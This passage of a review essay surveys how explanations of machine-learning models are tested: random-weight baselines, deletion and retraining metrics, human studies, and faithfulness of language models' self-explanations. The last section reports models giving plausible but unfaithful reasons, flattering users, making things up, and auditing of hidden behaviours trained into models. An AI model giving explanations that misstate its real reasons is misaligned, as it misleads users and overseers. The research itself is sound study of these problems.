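They also consider claims on the top rung largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a question about one input and one specified unit. We can answer that question, as with the loan model, by running the network again with one value changed. Their concern does apply to questions about a concept such as honesty, because someone must first establish which activations, if any, correspond to it.

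Neel Nanda and co-authors propose judging interpretability by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on such a task is evidence about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. For the lender, a circuit that reproduces every past decision may still be wrong about a new applicant like the neighbour.

### Explanations of random networks

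*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found statistically significant activity because it tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent mistake in AI research is to get a plausible explanation from a network that has learned nothing.

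Several popular methods for explaining models give plausible results even on networks with random weights. Some maps of important pixels look equally sensible after researchers randomise a network's weights. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models. Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from the activations, also succeed on random networks.

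The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to B copies of the network with randomised weights and compare the scores. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can be enough.

Three experiments each compared a trained model with 100 random copies. Probes on any layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the location of places from their names. The word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, accounted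 for about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers on top lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random layers.

The test measures what training added, so a layer can contain the information even when the result is negative. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The result also depends on how the random copies are made. In the geography experiment, the copies kept the trained embeddings, which isolates the contribution of the later layers.

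The test also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. The loan network would score far better than random copies of itself, but {H, A} and {H, B} would still be tied. *The Dead Salmons* therefore treats the test as a minimum requirement and non-identifiability as the deeper problem.

### Reasons made of concepts

Internal activations can also make sufficient and contrastive reasons easier to understand. A minimal set of pixels may guarantee a label but be hard for a person to interpret. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) replace pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They treat each concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. They find these directions by feeding captions to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space,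 and learning a linear map between CLIP's space and the classifier's. They erase a concept by changing the activations so that they point neither towards nor away from its direction.

A set of concepts S is sufficient if the classifier keeps its label whichever of the other concepts we erase. It is contrastive if erasing only concepts in S can change the label. As before, the explanations are the minimal sets. "Harbour" was sufficient for some pictures that the classifier correctly labelled "ship", and "forest" was sufficient for some pictures of deer. Both concepts describe the background, so such explanations can alert a developer that a classifier may be relying on the background rather than the subject of the picture.

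Checking sufficiency with 20 other concepts would take more than a million runs. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original label into a different one. Under this assumption, if the label stays the same when we erase all the other concepts at once, it also stays the same when we erase only some of them.

The paper reports evidence that the assumption fits its classifiers, but it isn't true of every model. It fails for the lender who approves people with exactly one of two features and refuses an applicant who has both. Erasing both features leaves the refusal in place, so neither seems to be needed if we look only at that run, but erasing just one leads to approval.

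Tests of the approach used three image classifiers and two image datasets. A few short explanations covered most of the images in a group, and they also applied to new images on which the classifier behaved the same way. In practice, however, erasing one concept can change the strength of others, so the guarantee is weaker than it is for individual pixels. Strictly speaking, "harbour was sufficient" refers to a direction that CLIP associates with captions about harbours. The classifier may be responding to harbours or just to still water next to concrete, and erasing the direction would have the same effect in both cases.

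## How explanations are tested

When a solver proves that {x2, x3} is a sufficient reason for refusing the applicant (1,0,0), nobody has to test the answer. The proof covers every input, which leaves only the logical description of the model and the choice of question to check. Most explanations in use come without a proof. A SHAP score estimated from samples, a heatmap over a photograph or a paragraph in which a language model gives its reasons may be wrong about the model, so someone has to test it by experiment.

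*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) distinguishes mathematical derivations, which show why a claim about a model must be true, from experiments, which show only that the claim is consistent with the cases observed. An experiment might switch off part of the model and watch the output. Such experiments usually aim to measure faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model actually computes.

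### Deleting features

Most tests of faithfulness delete the features that an explanation names and check whether the output changes. "Deleting" can mean removing words from a text, greying out pixels or replacing a value with a reference value. Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision it made on x, and let R be the set of features named. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

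sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the features in R makes the score fall sharply, and a low value for sufficiency, because keeping only those features leaves the score high. This "sufficiency" is weaker than a sufficient reason, because it is tested with only one replacement for the other features.

The two measures can contradict each other even when both explanations are correct. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a job and a guarantor or savings and a good record. An applicant has all four, and deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

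| Explanation | Decision without these features | Decision with only these features |
|---|---|---|
| job and guarantor | approve | approve |
| job and savings | refuse | refuse |

Comprehensiveness gives "job and savings" the best possible score and "job and guarantor" the worst. Sufficiency gives the opposite ranking. The rankings differ because "job and guarantor" is a sufficient reason and "job and savings" is a contrastive one, so each measure gives the higher score to the answer to a different question.

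Deleting part of an input can also produce one unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers part of a photograph and the model's label changes, the square itself may have caused the change, rather than the loss of what it covered.

Removing a suppressor variable, one of the noise-cancelling features discussed earlier, makes the model less accurate, so a method that marks it as important looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues count this as a failure of the test, and point out that Shapley values also rest on the idea of removing features, so the test has the same flaw as the method it is checking. The test is still right about the model, though, and misleads only someone who reads the score as a fact about the disease or debt the model predicts.

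### Retraining and randomising

In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", researchers delete from all the data the features that an explanation ranks highest, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, accuracy shouldn't fall just because the gaps are unfamiliar.

Because ROAR retrains the model, it tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose the lender's files contain two copies of each credit record, from two agencies, and its model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first copy is correct, but a model retrained without that copy would use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would mark the first as unimportant. Retraining doesn't help with suppressors either, because a model trained without the suppressor is also less accurate.

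A third test keeps the inputs the same and replaces the model's trained parameters with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned. Some heatmaps fail this test (see the discussion of random networks), and Haufe and colleagues note that heatmaps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. Passing the test proves little, because a wrong explanation can also change when the model does. For example, a faulty program that reversed the sign of every SHAP score would pass, but its output would show the refused applicant's missing guarantor as having helped her.

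### Data with known answers

Researchers can also build the data so that they know which features matter. Haufe and colleagues list benchmarks of this kind, including brain scans with artificial lesions and texts in which only certain words reveal a person's gender. The score is the overlap between the features the explanation marks and the ones the researchers planted.

A low score doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong, because the trained model may not have learned the planted rule. If researchers label the lender's six kinds of applicant using f, training may still produce g = x3, which fits those labels perfectly. A correct explanation of g would then score lower for leaving out the guarantor. Researchers can best avoid this problem by writing the model by hand as well as the data, but a method that works on a small handwritten model may not work on a large trained one. Haufe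 and colleagues accept that such benchmarks give only partial validation. The benchmarks are better at exposing bad methods, since one clear failure disproves the claim that a method always works.

The correct answers in a benchmark also depend on the question. A benchmark should mark a suppressor as a mistake if it tests for features associated with the target, but as correct if it tests for features the model uses.

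### When the tests disagree

These tests do not always favour the same methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and co-authors found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and that the method one metric ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. Haufe and colleagues cite a warning that developers could choose a metric that makes their own method look especially faithful.

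*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that most of this disagreement isn't measurement error. The paper rewrites eight metrics in a common form and finds that they differ in what they take the explanation to claim, which changed inputs they compare, and how they combine the results. It also proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third metric, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, whichever two of the metrics one compares. Infidelity applies to scores. It adds up the scores φ of the features, weighted by how much a random change I alters each one, and compares the sum with the actual change in output:

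infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

If the metrics measure different things, averaging them won't give the explanation's true faithfulness. Someone has to decide which claim the explanation makes, and the paper tries this for US credit refusals. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using a version of the Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile to choose the reasons given in a refusal letter. Official guidance and the letter's purpose both support using a reference profile close to the line between approval and refusal, so this part of the choice is well justified.

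The Shapley value's treatment of interactions is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter listing the top two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the lender's figure for credit use is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

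Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this letter but fail for overdetermined refusals. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit. The paper doesn't offer a replacement rule, which seems right, since sufficient and contrastive reasons answer different questions and no single list of features can answer both.

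### Accuracy again, with the model as the target

Simulatability is closer to what people want from an explanation. Someone reads the explanation and predicts the model's output on new inputs, and the score is the share of correct predictions. This is the same as held-out accuracy, except that the correct label is the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

Like held-out accuracy, the result of a simulatability test also depends on which inputs are chosen. Suppose the lender uses f but tells the refused applicant only that she has no good credit record. If she concludes that a good record is the whole rule, she is in effect using g. She will correctly predict every decision in the lender's files and be wrong only about (1,1,0), her own case with a guarantor added. The test will miss her mistake unless its new inputs include that case.

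### Do correct explanations help people?

Most researchers who improve a faithfulness metric assume that people will understand the model better as a result, but few check. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The figures are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a small sample.

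*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier human studies. In one, people identifying birds with an AI's help did worse when its explanations were deliberately wrong, especially if they weren't experts. Studies with architectural styles and logic puzzles found similar harm. But these experiments measured how well people did the task, and people can do badly because they trusted an AI that was wrong, even if they didn't misunderstand how it works. Another study, by Colin and co-authors, asked people to predict a model's output after learning from heatmaps. It found no clear link between the heatmaps' faithfulness scores and people's accuracy, and on some datasets the link was negative. However, the heatmaps came from different methods and differed in how complicated they looked.

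Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of heatmap explanations while keeping their look the same. They recruited 200 people with university degrees and showed them wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line was random except for one stretch, 15% of its length, which contained an added peak for class A or valley for class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid this stretch, so people needed the heatmap to find it. The fully correct heatmap covered the right stretch. In the other versions, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch.

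Each participant saw only one version, in 20 practice trials that revealed the AI's answer and 20 test trials that didn't. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Participants | Average accuracy on test trials | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

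People were clearly less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a drop of almost 15 points to a slight rise. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold above 70%, below which more errors make no difference. A simpler reading is that people at 70% were already close to guessing, so they could not get much less accurate.

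The average scores don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test trials right, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. So a correct explanation helped some people understand but wasn't enough for others. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could name the rule, and nine described a wrong one.

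People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. So when users say in a questionnaire that an explanation helped them, their answer is weak evidence that it did.

The experiment used no real AI; the computer assigned the classes by the planted rule. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a heatmap with 55% overlap is worse than none. Errors in real heatmaps are also less regular than sideways shifts. Still, it is the first controlled test of *degrees* of correctness, and it gives little support for treating a small gain on a faithfulness metric as a gain for users.

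### Language models that explain themselves

Unlike a heatmap, a language model can give reasons for its answer in plain words. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people find these self-explanations convincing, but that it is unclear whether they describe how the model reached its answer. The model generates an explanation like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the earlier computation. For example, a model that refused a loan because of the applicant's surname could cite her missing credit record, the reason a sensible loan officer would give. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models tend to tell users what they want to hear and sometimes make things up, and that their self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

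Early tests put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. These tests become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less likely to be misled by the hint. Another early study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the faithfulness of explanations depended heavily on the model and the task.

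More recent work tests counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answer to a changed question. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both of the model's answers are true. The test is harder to apply to longer outputs. A reader may correctly infer that a news summary will mention the Olympic opening ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

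A reader might have guessed the model's answer without any explanation, so researchers now usually measure the improvement. In the protocol described in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then sees the same material with the explanation added. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

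normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The study applied this method to 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Six of the seven datasets described a person, such as a patient or an employee, and required a yes-or-no prediction, for example whether the patient had heart disease. The seventh contained moral dilemmas. The original and changed questions came from 7,000 pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas.

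Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were bad enough that all five predictors got the changed case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped predictors more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they interpret as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent across model families, but the other models' explanations still produced around 90% of the gain. Apparently, the predictors benefited mostly from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

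*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar two-phase test with both human readers and language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

It is less clear that such results extend to everyday use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in responses to real user prompts and then edited the prompts to find the cause. When given a short piece of code that picks a random number, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. Misleading input names seem to have caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

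Using thirty responses per prompt also deals with a problem raised in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it shifted the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the shift was at most 15.

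Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activations into descriptions. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. The descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever a claim that one caused the other. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier contests, where auditors looked for a hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method for making models' explanations more faithful that gained 35 points in tests with planted hints but only 2 points on general benchmark questions. Mayne and colleagues' questions, which describe each patient or employee by a short list of features, are probably closer to the tests with planted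 hints or behaviours than to the general benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of such experiments. The models then predicted more accurately how edits would change their own behaviour, including on prompts from new sources. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results.

### Proposed standards

With so many tests, researchers have begun to propose standards for what an explanation must achieve. They apply to different things.

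| Standard | Applies to | What one has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Haufe and colleagues' six steps | a new explanation method | It solves a formal problem that comes from users' needs |
| Merry and colleagues' criterion | a whole model | There is a verified claim about every part and about how the parts combine |
| Barbiero and colleagues' definition | a model and its user | The user reaches the same output as the model on every input |
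| Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist | a research paper | Its claims are precise and refutable, and it tests them on real users |

Haufe and colleagues want developers to ask users what they need to know, turn the answer into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Developers would next analyse the method theoretically and test it on data with known answers, leaving improvements such as robustness until last. The weak point is translating users' needs into mathematics. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove a formalisation right, and recommend that users and experts agree on it together.

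Merry and colleagues set a test for calling a model "inherently explainable". People often apply this label to regressions and decision trees without argument. To meet the test, someone must divide the model into parts, state what each part does and how the parts combine, and support each statement with evidence that the audience accepts. Merry and colleagues did this for PREDICT, a formula for the risk of heart disease that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use, with 12 statements about its inputs, four about groups of inputs and one about the total. A model that passes counts as inherently explainable, but one that fails may still be explainable in some other way. The evidence concerns only the model, so a model that passes can still be wrong about the world.

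Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make perfect simulatability the definition. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to the user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

An explanation passes the test if translating the model's output gives the same result as translating the input and having a user work out the answer. Checking every input is impractical for large inputs, since even 100 black-or-white pixels allow about 10³⁰ pictures. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose models that first reduce the input to a few concepts, such as "red" or "round", so that users have fewer combinations to check.

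A user can pass this test and still have the meanings wrong. In the loan model, x1 and x2 play identical roles. Someone who swaps their meanings, taking x1 for the guarantor and x2 for the job, will still predict all eight decisions correctly, but will tell the refused applicant to find a job when she already has one. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example with number concepts and conclude that the translation needs separate evidence.

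The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues has five points: a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. By their count, only 11% of the 617 papers formally defined their goal, while 77% proposed a new method. The requirement that claims be refutable resembles Lee and colleagues' demand that interpretations be falsifiable. It may be the most useful of the five because researchers can apply it without agreeing on what an explanation is.

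### Correct but useless

One objection to all these standards is that an explanation can meet them formally and still not help the person who asked for it. Merry and colleagues raise this objection to their own standard. For a regression with 10,000 features, one can state exactly what each feature adds and correctly say that the model sums the results, but they call this explanation "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous". Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a lump in a breast scan when the radiologist has already found it and needs to know what to do next. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only 35% used numerical metrics.

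Merry and colleagues reply by making the audience part of the definition, so something its audience can't understand doesn't count as an explanation. This excludes the 10,000-feature regression, unless its features fall into meaningful groups. But they also let the audience decide what evidence is adequate, and audiences make mistakes. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the people given the worst heatmaps thought they understood the AI.

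Haufe and colleagues argue that the criterion is wrong and that a better one should be derived from what users need. They also warn against relying on human judgement alone, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that reveals a pattern nobody knew about. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise: treat the usefulness of each metric as a hypothesis, test it with people doing a specific task, and use the metric as a substitute for such tests only if it predicts how well people do. This seems the most practical of the three replies, though it requires a new study for each kind of task.

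Some researchers would rather keep inventing methods and leave the foundations for later, as in deep learning, where working systems came long before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear sign of progress in its measurably more accurate predictions, and that explainability has no such sign. Simulatability could perhaps become one, provided that the people who choose the new inputs aren't also promoting the explanation.
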